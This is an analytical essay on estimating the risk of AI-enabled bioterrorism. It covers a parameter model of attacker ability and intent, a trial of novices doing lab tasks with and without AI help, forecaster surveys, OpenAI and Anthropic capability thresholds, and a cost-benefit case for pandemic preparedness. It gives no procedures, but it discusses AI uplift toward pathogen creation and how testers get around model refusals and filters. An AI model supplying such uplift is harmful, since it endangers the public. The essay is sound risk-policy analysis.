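Estimates of **ability** rested on opinion, because Righetti knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts do this sort of laboratory work. The FRI survey implied about 11 per cent for PhDs and 1 per cent for science graduates, while an earlier panel of 12 experts had given highly skilled people 55 to 75 per cent. To allow for people who give up, he looked at how long terrorists had spent preparing attacks and checked the result against studies of dieters, New Year's resolutions and gym members. He concluded that about half drop out each time the required effort doubles.

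The report estimates the chance that an attacker would avoid being caught from the success rates of other crimes. Two of 32 recorded plots to kill an American president since the Second World War injured their target (6 per cent), 10 of 48 lone attempts to acquire biological agents succeeded (21 per cent), and so did 18 of 23 sophisticated heists (78 per cent). None of these closely resembles the event in question, and the choice among them changes the result thirteenfold. The report is also inconsistent. Its text mentions raising the figure for non-experts to 50 per cent, but its tables use 26 or 33 per cent, and a label describes these figures as the share who would be caught when they are the share who would succeed.

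The estimate of **intent** has the weakest basis. Righetti counts the two science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic disease as two cases in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million a year. Even if both belong in the count, two cases are statistically compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7 cases over the same person-years. He compares this rate with attempts on American presidents, about 0.1 per million a year, and his estimate of 0.03 lies between the two. He largely set aside the survey answers, which ranged from below 0.01 to 100 per million. He assumes that PhDs are ten times as likely to try as other graduates, on the grounds that they know more about the possibility and have more hope of success. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher, but one suspect isn't enough to establish a ratio.

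The probability of **spread** is the product of three judged probabilities, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, which Righetti gives as about 20. The estimate draws heavily on private conversations. He withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, which is reasonable but means readers can't check it. Survey respondents clustered at high and low values, so he gave their answers little weight.

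Estimates of the number of deaths are based on natural epidemics, including the historical series that Marani and colleagues analysed. The records are good, but a deliberately released virus might be more or less deadly than a natural one. Righetti uses a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths. As with other pandemic estimates, the result depends on how one treats the worst cases. In most of his sources, leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million.

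### From 0.15 to 1 per cent

Righetti's baseline result is a 0.15 per cent chance per year of such an epidemic, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. He then supposes that a trial finds that AI helps an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus in three months, and that AI also helps them write plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. If nobody adds safeguards, the yearly chance rises to about 1 per cent, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. (The web page for the report, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives 0.1 and 0.6 per cent as his conclusion, but in the report itself those are the reviewers' medians.)

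A trial could supply only part of this increase. Multiplying Righetti's average number of capable people in each group by his rates of intent gives the attempts we should expect in 1,000 years:

| Group | Capable today | Attempts today | Attempts with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 22,000 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Science graduates | 100,000 | 3.0 | 66 |
| Others | 49,000 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| Total | 171,000 | 10.1 | 89 |

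On these rough figures, attempts by capable people increase about ninefold, while the chance of an epidemic in the full simulation increases sevenfold. If AI changed only the ability of science graduates, the total would be about 40, a fourfold increase. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also double the ability of PhDs, increase that of other people tenfold, and double the share of non-experts who want to try, because they would expect to succeed. These assumptions are plausible, but no laboratory trial could confirm the one about intent. The evasion rate doesn't change, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel out the lower natural talent of the people it brings in.

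Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were 0.1 per cent today (range 0.01 to 1) and 0.6 per cent with AI help (0.1 to 3.3). The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before giving their figures, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. For some parameters, individual reviewers' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap. His model and the FRI survey are also not independent, since he helped write the survey and used its answers in the model.

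### Why the numbers do not multiply out

Multiplying Righetti's 0.15 per cent by his 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. He calculated his results by simulation. A computer drew a value for each parameter from its range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. He reports the median, with half of the simulated results above it and half below.

A few very large values can pull an average far above the median. If an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median is 1 million and the average is 3.7 million. Righetti's 2.5 million appears to be an average raised in this way. If his range follows a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by ten, its median is 1 million and its average is about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15 per cent by the median gives 1,500, which is closer to his 2,000, and rounding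 may explain some of the remaining gap. Mixing medians and averages probably also explains why the three groups of capable people add up to 171,000 while the report gives a median total of 89,000.

The difference matters for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because that decision depends on the expected loss, which is an average. Righetti's range for yearly deaths today is 146 to 35,000. If the simulated results follow the same kind of curve, the average is about 8,000, four times his headline figure. With AI help, the average would be nearly 60,000, compared with his headline figure of 14,000. His headline figures are therefore low for this purpose, even if all his assumptions are correct.

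### Novices in a laboratory

A randomized trial has since tested part of the ability parameter with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Righetti was a senior author of this study too. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks chosen to represent the work of making a virus. Of these participants, 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

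Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. They calculate that, at the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is more informative about large effects. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95 per cent range for AI's effect, between a fall of about 10 percentage points and a rise of about 7. The 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario is outside that range, so models of that date probably did not have so large an effect, at least on these tasks. His scenario, however, concerns a complete procedure over three months, whereas participants in the trial did separate tasks over eight weeks and were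 given all the equipment.

Other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. On the core task that most people managed, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and lower success with AI.

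Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or did not know what to ask. The models often gave incorrect answers on one of the harder tasks, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An AI can match virologists on a test and still be of limited use to a beginner in the laboratory. But newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

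### How the trial changed the forecasts

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict the trial's main result before it was known:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups of respondents overestimated both the novices' ability and the help they would get from AI, and the people who knew most about virology made the largest errors. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, this is a rare check of such forecasters against a result, and it should reduce confidence in the survey estimates of ability.

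Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

The respondents also gave estimates for a scenario in which a later trial found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without. Their median rose from 0.3 to only 0.7 per cent. In Righetti's model, a smaller gain of 10 percentage points multiplies the risk by seven. Part of the difference arises because FRI's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with how many novices can make a virus. The respondents may also have expected safeguards to follow such a result, whereas Righetti's figure assumes none. Or they may have adjusted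 a familiar number upwards without working through the stages.

Two other recent forecasts are even harder to compare, and neither can be used as a probability of an AI-enabled pandemic. In late 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7 per cent probability that human bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030. That is nearly 2 per cent a year, but it includes epidemics among animals and plants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about AI-related catastrophes of any kind that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

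### Whether to put numbers on it at all

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) doubted that the evidence justified so much concern. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the studies available at the time. In an early study, students without scientific training used AI to plan an attack, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, included such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Peppin and colleagues also objected that information is only an early requirement for an attack, and that nobody had shown how better access to it would affect the chance of harm. They called existing accounts of the danger speculative and asked for analysis of every step from obtaining information to causing harm.

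Their verdict on the models of 2024 doesn't establish anything about those of 2026, and they didn't claim it did. They were also a little too confident in their reading of the evidence, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, as the power calculation for Hong and colleagues' trial shows. But that trial, the largest of its kind, supports their suspicion that a model's impressive answers may not lead to success in a laboratory.

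Righetti's model is in a sense the whole-chain analysis they asked for. He argues that a simple model with visible assumptions lets people see where they disagree, and he published an interactive version whose parameters readers can change. If a sceptic accepts his other assumptions but replaces the AI scenario with the 1.4-fold improvement from the trial, for everyone except PhDs, attempts per 1,000 years rise from 10.1 to about 11.5, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to about 0.17 per cent. The disagreement between 0.17 and 1 per cent is then mostly about how much AI helps novices, which a trial with newer models could measure.

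Other researchers want to make such estimates more systematic. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that experts estimate each parameter for five levels of AI ability, discuss their answers and then estimate again to reduce overconfidence. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a preliminary workshop of this kind on cyber attacks. Discussion can help experts notice a misread question or recall a forgotten fact, but it can't give them data on cases that nobody has observed.

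This limits the modellers' reply most when they estimate intent. Righetti's estimate for science graduates ranges from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a factor of 100, and no trial will narrow that range. He suggests that government agencies with secret information might do better. The National Research Council criticised the 2006 bioterrorism assessment because its output looked more precise than its inputs, and the same criticism would apply if officials quoted Righetti's 1 per cent without its range. Ten years without an AI-enabled pandemic would do little to test his total, just as ten years without a laboratory accident would do little to test estimates of that risk.

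## How AI developers decide without a base rate

AI developers release new models every few months, and no estimate like Righetti's is firm enough to show whether a release is safe. The largest companies therefore base their decisions on what a model can do. A developer sets a capability threshold, which is a level of ability it considers dangerous, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards before releasing it.

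### From test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI decides which abilities to track without asking how likely they are to lead to such harm. It tracks an ability if testers can measure it, if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, if the tools of 2021 could not have produced the same outcome, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

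Biology and chemistry form one of three tracked areas, with two thresholds called High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two thresholds for such weapons:

| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | Compared with | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with basic technical training | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards before release |
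| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the whole job itself | Mainly creating a highly dangerous new threat | Not stated | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and using it | Not stated | Keep or improve its existing protections |
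| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers |

OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses questions, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can order a deeper study, for example in a laboratory. If the model counts as High, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, and report how well the safeguards work. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

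Developers use judgement even when they have a score. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of knowledge about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3 per cent right and Astra 63.3 per cent. The gap presumably comes from refusals, since the underlying model is the same. Both scores are below the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. But OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises GPT-Rosalind-6 to 85 per cent. This adjustment probably overstates the model's knowledge, but that is the safer error. With the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the threshold on three of four tests, and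 OpenAI classified it as High.

Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance too. It stopped in October 2024 because its best tests kept changing and fixed ones might miss new dangers. Anthropic now argues its case in writing, partly in Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months. A written argument can include more kinds of evidence than a test score, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

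### Decisions on three models

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe biological risks. Three months later it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it added the safeguards as a precaution.

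The developer can defend the decision without knowing whether the model had reached the threshold. Suppose safeguards would cost $20 million, and leaving them off a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of harm on average. As with the vaccine stockpile, adding them is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds the cost divided by the harm, which here is 1 per cent.

But the $2 billion is an average over all possible outcomes, and in most cases nobody would attempt an attack. Estimating it therefore requires judging how likely an attack is. A precautionary classification removes the need to be sure of the model's ability, but it still depends on a rough estimate of the probability of an attack, which the approach was meant to make unnecessary.

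The trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran that summer, found no clear benefit to novices from models from around that time, so OpenAI may have acted earlier than it needed to. But OpenAI had to decide before the result was known, so this is not a criticism of its decision.

Anthropic faced a harder case in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. Its system card (the safety document published with a model) stated that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The two statements are compatible because the threshold, as currently worded, requires that a model be able to replace a scarce specialist, and a model can help a team a great deal without doing that.

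However, the wording was only about two weeks old. Anthropic had revised this threshold on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern", and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revision among the changes to its policy. The new definition may well be better, since it is more specific about who the attackers are and what they lack. But Anthropic should expect people to ask whether the model would have crossed the old threshold, because it announced that the model was below the new one so soon after the change.

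In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not for novel weapons. Anthropic therefore had to maintain protections such as filters that block dangerous answers, checks on users exempt from the filters, and security against theft of the model.

A verdict of "not reached" is becoming harder to support. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out a different threshold, for automating AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on those assessments alone. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it now published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made a similar admission about biology in the Opus 4.5 system card, writing that it could rule out its higher weapons threshold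 less clearly than it would like and that a clear verdict might soon be difficult or impossible. It has since reworded that threshold, but judging whether an AI can replace one of a few hundred specialists still requires some of those specialists.

### Closer to precaution than to preparedness

| | What triggers action | What it acts on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial risk | A rate calculated from past events | The losses or death rate of a group | Before the next events, and again when paying for them |
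| Capability threshold | A model's tested ability | The model and access to it | Before release, or during development at the highest level |
| Preparedness | The supposition that the event will happen | Vital systems and the capacity to respond | Built before the event, works once it has begun |

Despite its name, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly describes precaution. Its main measures are meant to prevent an AI-enabled attack, and they would not help a hospital once one had begun. OpenAI also justifies them on typically precautionary grounds, saying that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

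Both companies' plans include a little preparedness in Collier and Lakoff's sense. OpenAI would contribute to better "pandemic preparedness" if a model reached the Critical level in biology. Anthropic would propose policies for early detection and response if a model reached its threshold for novel weapons. These are promises to help others prepare, since neither company runs hospitals or stores vaccines.

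A capability threshold also resembles the 2009 pandemic alert system, which prompted governments to order vaccine once the virus had spread far enough, even if it was mild. A threshold prompts a developer to add safeguards once a model is capable enough, regardless of how many people want to misuse it. A developer's tests mainly help estimate one of the six quantities in Righetti's model, the ability to make a virus. This is sensible in that ability is the quantity a developer can measure and limit. But two models with the same score could pose very different risks if one is available to a few hundred approved laboratories and the other to anyone with an internet connection.

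OpenAI uses this difference to reduce how much precaution hinders research. Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions on the biological-risk test, and legitimate researchers ask many such questions too. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused only 9.4 per cent, but according to Infobae, OpenAI offers it only to organisations that can show a legitimate purpose and control who uses it. They must also have qualified people review its output before it informs an experiment. Giving vetted biologists a less restricted model is a reasonable way to keep precaution in proportion to the threat.

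### The missing probability target

In other dangerous industries, regulators say how much risk is too much. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one severely damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparable figure for a biological catastrophe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, criticizes the framework because it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

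To see what a target would add, suppose a regulator allowed AI to raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by no more than 0.01 percentage points. In Righetti's scenario AI raises it from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, or by 0.85 points. The share of this extra risk that safeguards must remove is

1 − 0.01 / 0.85 ≈ 98.8 per cent

The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that strong safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. That would not be nearly enough. If AI adds only 0.02 percentage points, as a sceptic might think, safeguards that remove half of the added risk would be enough. A target would give developers and critics something definite to argue about, and would show that "sufficient" safeguards could mean very different things. They would still have to decide which estimate of the added risk to use.

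Developers reply that their field can't yet support such figures. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it is working towards safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It calls them an aspiration because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

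This reply is only partly convincing. Nuclear engineers also had very few damaged cores to count, so they estimated the chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, which fail often enough to have a record. AI developers could do the same for some parts of the problem, for example by counting how often skilled testers get past a filter. OpenAI already expects its staff to set a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard, so a published target for the failure rate of safeguards looks feasible now. A target for the whole risk is much harder, because there is no similar record of frequent failures from which to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic.

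Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, raises another objection to fixed probabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects comparing AI development to a throw of dice with a set chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. He is right about that, but it is not a reason to reject a risk target. Aviation authorities set targets for aircraft failure rates precisely because engineers can change them.

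European rules go slightly further than the companies' own. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help them comply with the AI Act, agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of each major risk. The estimates can be in numbers or words, so a developer can comply by describing a biological attack as unlikely but very harmful. Signatories also agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept, using levels defined by what a model can do. This is close to what the companies were already doing, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that their frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

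### Companies that set their own limits

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it, or change the consequences of crossing it. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic explains that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most advanced models in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

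OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is coherent, because one company's safeguards achieve less when an attacker can use another company's model. But unlike aircraft safety standards, the clause makes the acceptable level of risk depend on the least careful competitor.

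OpenAI has also reached a threshold before its rules were ready. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, although not in biology, and described stronger safeguards for it, but the framework update was unfinished. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that OpenAI considered the framework out of date and was rewriting it. News reports up to early December mention no completed version. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report for a Russian technology site, says that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had been responsible for the work, and divided its duties, including biological risk, among other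 units.

Outside reviewers could make the limits that developers set for themselves more credible, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to use them for a biological finding. OpenAI brings in independent testers if they are available and it thinks a model warrants outside testing. Anthropic requires an external review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

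Both companies say they would prefer common rules. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be easier to compare between companies than a collection of private tests. But it measures general ability, so on its own it would be even less useful than the present tests for judging whether a novice could make a virus.

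## Whether preparedness fits AI-enabled pandemics

AI developers largely set their own limits, and a government that doubts those limits can still prepare for a pandemic in case they fail. Someone who favours this could argue for it in four steps:

1. An AI-enabled pandemic has no base rate.
2. Without a base rate, actuarial assessment cannot guide policy.
3. The harm would pass through the same vital systems (hospitals, supply chains, essential workers) as in any other pandemic.
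4. So governments should strengthen those systems.

If the argument works, officials need not wait for forecasters to agree on whether the yearly probability is closer to 0.3 or 1.5 per cent.

### Records of parts of the event

The first step is true of the event as a whole but not of all its parts. Natural epidemics and laboratory trials provide figures for some of the parts, but there is very little evidence about intent.

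Companies that make DNA to order may soon supply some of the missing data. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthesis screening, which means checking what customers order and who they are. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that screening services will have to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and that suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. Most flagged orders will probably come from legitimate researchers, and a careful attacker might never be flagged. But if investigators follow up the reports and publish how many were serious, analysts will have incidents to count, as aviation authorities did once pilots began reporting near misses.

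### The break-even probability

The second step overlooks how little an official may need to know. As with the smallpox vaccine stockpile, she only has to judge whether the probability is above the level at which a programme pays for itself, called the break-even probability:

break-even probability = yearly cost / (share of the loss prevented × loss)

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year and would prevent 20 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. It prevents $2 trillion if a pandemic occurs, so the break-even probability is

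$10 billion / $2,000 billion = 0.5 per cent a year

Someone who puts the probability at 0.6 per cent should support the programme, and so should someone who puts it ten times higher, at 6 per cent.

The programme may pass this test on natural pandemics alone, without counting any added risk from AI. If a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the programme prevents an average of $20 billion of losses a year, twice its cost. If AI adds 0.85 percentage points to that probability, as in Righetti's scenario without safeguards, and every resulting epidemic would also cost $10 trillion, the average benefit rises to $37 billion a year.

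The share of the loss that the programme prevents matters as much as the probability of a pandemic, and it may be harder to defend. If the programme prevented 2 per cent of the loss instead of 20, the break-even probability would be 5 per cent, and the risk of natural pandemics would no longer justify it. Countries' readiness scores had at best a fragile connection with their COVID-19 deaths, so it isn't safe to assume that a new office with a response plan would prevent 20 per cent of the loss.

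### Vaccine factories before the pandemic

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, examined a programme whose effects are easier to estimate. They asked whether governments should pay for vaccine factories in advance or wait until a pandemic begins. Their plan would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to maintain. It would let manufacturers produce enough vaccine for 70 per cent of the world's population within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited.

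They started from a corrected version of Marani and colleagues' epidemic series, which puts the yearly probability of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1 per cent. For each level of severity, they added up the value of the deaths (at $1.3 million each), the lost economic output and the lost schooling. The average loss came to $712 billion a year, more than the American defence budget at the time.

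The estimate of lost output is rough because Glennerster and colleagues fitted it to only five epidemics. Their curve implies that COVID-19 cost about 1.2 per cent of world output a year, but they list the actual figure as 3.6 per cent. Deaths make up 73 per cent of the total loss, which reduces the effect of this error.

After discounting future costs and benefits, they found that the plan would avert an extra $539 billion of losses in the next significant pandemic, at an extra cost of $35 billion. The gain over waiting is therefore $504 billion. They then changed their assumptions one at a time:

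| Assumption changed | Gain over waiting |
|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $293 billion |
| Pandemics twice as likely | $749 billion |
| Vaccines can avert 30% of the harm, not 50% | $288 billion |
| No upper limit on severity below human extinction | $1,255 billion |

Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than assumed for the plan to no longer be worth its cost, which would put the yearly probability of one like COVID-19 at about 0.05 per cent. Several smaller errors in the same direction could together have the same effect, but the margin for error is large.

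The 1 per cent may itself be wrong. It corresponds to 0.32 deaths a year per thousand people, or about 7.6 million deaths in three years, but the study lists 21.3 million deaths for COVID-19. For a pandemic that deadly, the study's formula gives slightly less than 0.5 per cent, and the invented programme above would narrowly fail the test. But a loss of $10 trillion is far too low for such a pandemic. The deaths alone would be a loss of $27.7 trillion, and Glennerster and colleagues put the lost output at $13.8 trillion and the lost schooling at $10 trillion or more. With a total loss of $51.5 trillion, the break-even probability falls to about 0.1 per cent, so natural pandemics still pass easily.

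So the second step is false for general preparedness, but this helps the conclusion, because officials can justify vaccine factories from the record of natural pandemics without any estimate for AI-enabled ones.

That estimate could still affect how many factories to build. But according to Glennerster and colleagues, spending $113 billion at the start instead of $60 billion would raise the gain to $705 billion, so even the larger plan would be worth its cost without any contribution from AI. In 2023 they reported that manufacturers were shutting down some of the capacity they had built for COVID-19. Companies have little reason to keep it because they sold vaccine for between $6 and $40, although by one estimate a year's capacity to vaccinate one person was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021.

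Idle factories can also fail when they are needed. During COVID-19, contamination prevented the American company Emergent BioSolutions from delivering vaccine under its reserve contracts. Glennerster and colleagues would therefore encourage owners to make other vaccines between pandemics, which keeps the factories working and recovers part of the cost.

### Attacks worse than natural pandemics

The third step is correct in that responding to any pandemic would require nurses, masks and electricity, but the amounts needed may differ. Glennerster and colleagues capped severity at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, or about 140 million deaths a year at today's population. Natural epidemics since 1600 give some support for such a cap, but they are a poor guide to what someone might choose to release.

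Removing the limit more than doubles the value of the vaccine factories, so the possibility of a worse pandemic strengthens the case for building them, but they still might not be enough. A power company that needs at least 70 per cent of its operators could keep running if a natural pandemic kept 20 per cent of them at home. If a deliberate pandemic kept 40 per cent at home, the company's preparations might achieve almost nothing, because the system fails all at once instead of in proportion to the number of people missing.

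The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* goes further and calls a biological attack by a minimally trained person using AI "nearly impossible to prepare for". But its recommendations suggest that preparation is possible. They include monitoring wastewater and air across the country, approving tests that can identify unfamiliar pathogens, and securing the capacity to make vaccines quickly. An attacker might defeat any one of these measures, but a government with all three would be much better prepared than one with none.

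A deliberate attack, unlike a natural pandemic, also creates the task of finding out who was responsible. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter of *Deterrence by Resilience* to attribution, which they discuss as a form of deterrence. Their title suggests that resilience can deter attackers too. If it does, preparation lowers the probability of an attack as well as the damage, and a break-even calculation that includes only the damage undervalues preparation. However, nobody can count the attacks that were deterred, and deterrence would not prevent an accident.

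### Whether to release a model

Even if governments should strengthen vital systems, this tells a developer very little about whether to release a model. Suppose an epidemic would cost $3 trillion, roughly the value of 2.5 million deaths at $1.3 million each, and that preparation would reduce the loss by a fifth. The expected yearly cost of the risk that AI adds would then be:

| Added by AI | Without preparation | With preparation |
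|---|---|---|
| 0.02 percentage points | $0.6 billion | $0.48 billion |
| 0.85 percentage points | $25.5 billion | $20.4 billion |

Preparation changes the estimated harm by a fifth, while the choice between a sceptic's estimate and Righetti's scenario changes it more than fortyfold. A developer weighing that harm against the model's benefits still has to address the disagreement about probability, even if hospitals are well stocked.

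Good preparation also makes a release look less harmful. A company might then treat publicly funded stockpiles as a reason to spend less on its own safeguards. Governments can reduce this temptation by setting rules for models separately from their public health budgets.

### Which measures need a threat probability

Current proposals differ in how much they depend on the disputed estimates:

| Measure | What it helps against | Probability it depends on |
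|---|---|---|
| Pathogen surveillance | Any outbreak | Natural pandemics |
| Vaccine capacity | Outbreaks that a vaccine can stop | Natural pandemics |
| Protective equipment | Most outbreaks | Natural pandemics for ordinary stocks, deliberate attack for larger ones |
| Synthesis screening | Deliberate misuse, with or without AI | Deliberate attack |
| Model restrictions | Misuse of AI | Attack that AI makes possible |

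Surveillance is the easiest preparedness measure to justify, since a system that detects an unfamiliar virus in wastewater is useful wherever the virus came from. The Belfer Center judges American outbreak detection too reactive, because health authorities often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. It wants better monitoring in rural areas and a single system that combines wastewater, air, genetic and clinical data.

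Glennerster and colleagues think their argument also applies to protective equipment, but that spare capacity is worth less for masks than for vaccines because manufacturers can increase mask production more easily. In an attack that spreads quickly, however, nurses and power station operators would need protection before factories had increased production enough. An official who wants to store enough good respirators for every essential worker, beyond what a natural pandemic would require, needs some view of how likely such an attack is.

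The case for model restrictions depends most heavily on the AI estimate. Using the figures in the table on release, and leaving preparation aside, a rule that halved the added risk would be worth $12.75 billion a year on the higher estimate and $0.3 billion on the lower one. If the rule cost companies and researchers $1 billion a year, it would easily pass the test on the higher estimate but fail on the lower one. In the United States, developers' capability thresholds and the accompanying safeguards remain mostly voluntary.

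### Synthesis screening in 2026

Screening covers more threats than model restrictions but fewer than general preparedness. It does nothing against a natural pandemic, but it could also stop a trained biologist who needs no help from an AI model.

American screening policy has changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding, which a new executive order revoked in mid-2025. The White House issued its policy in November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and it will take full effect in October 2027.

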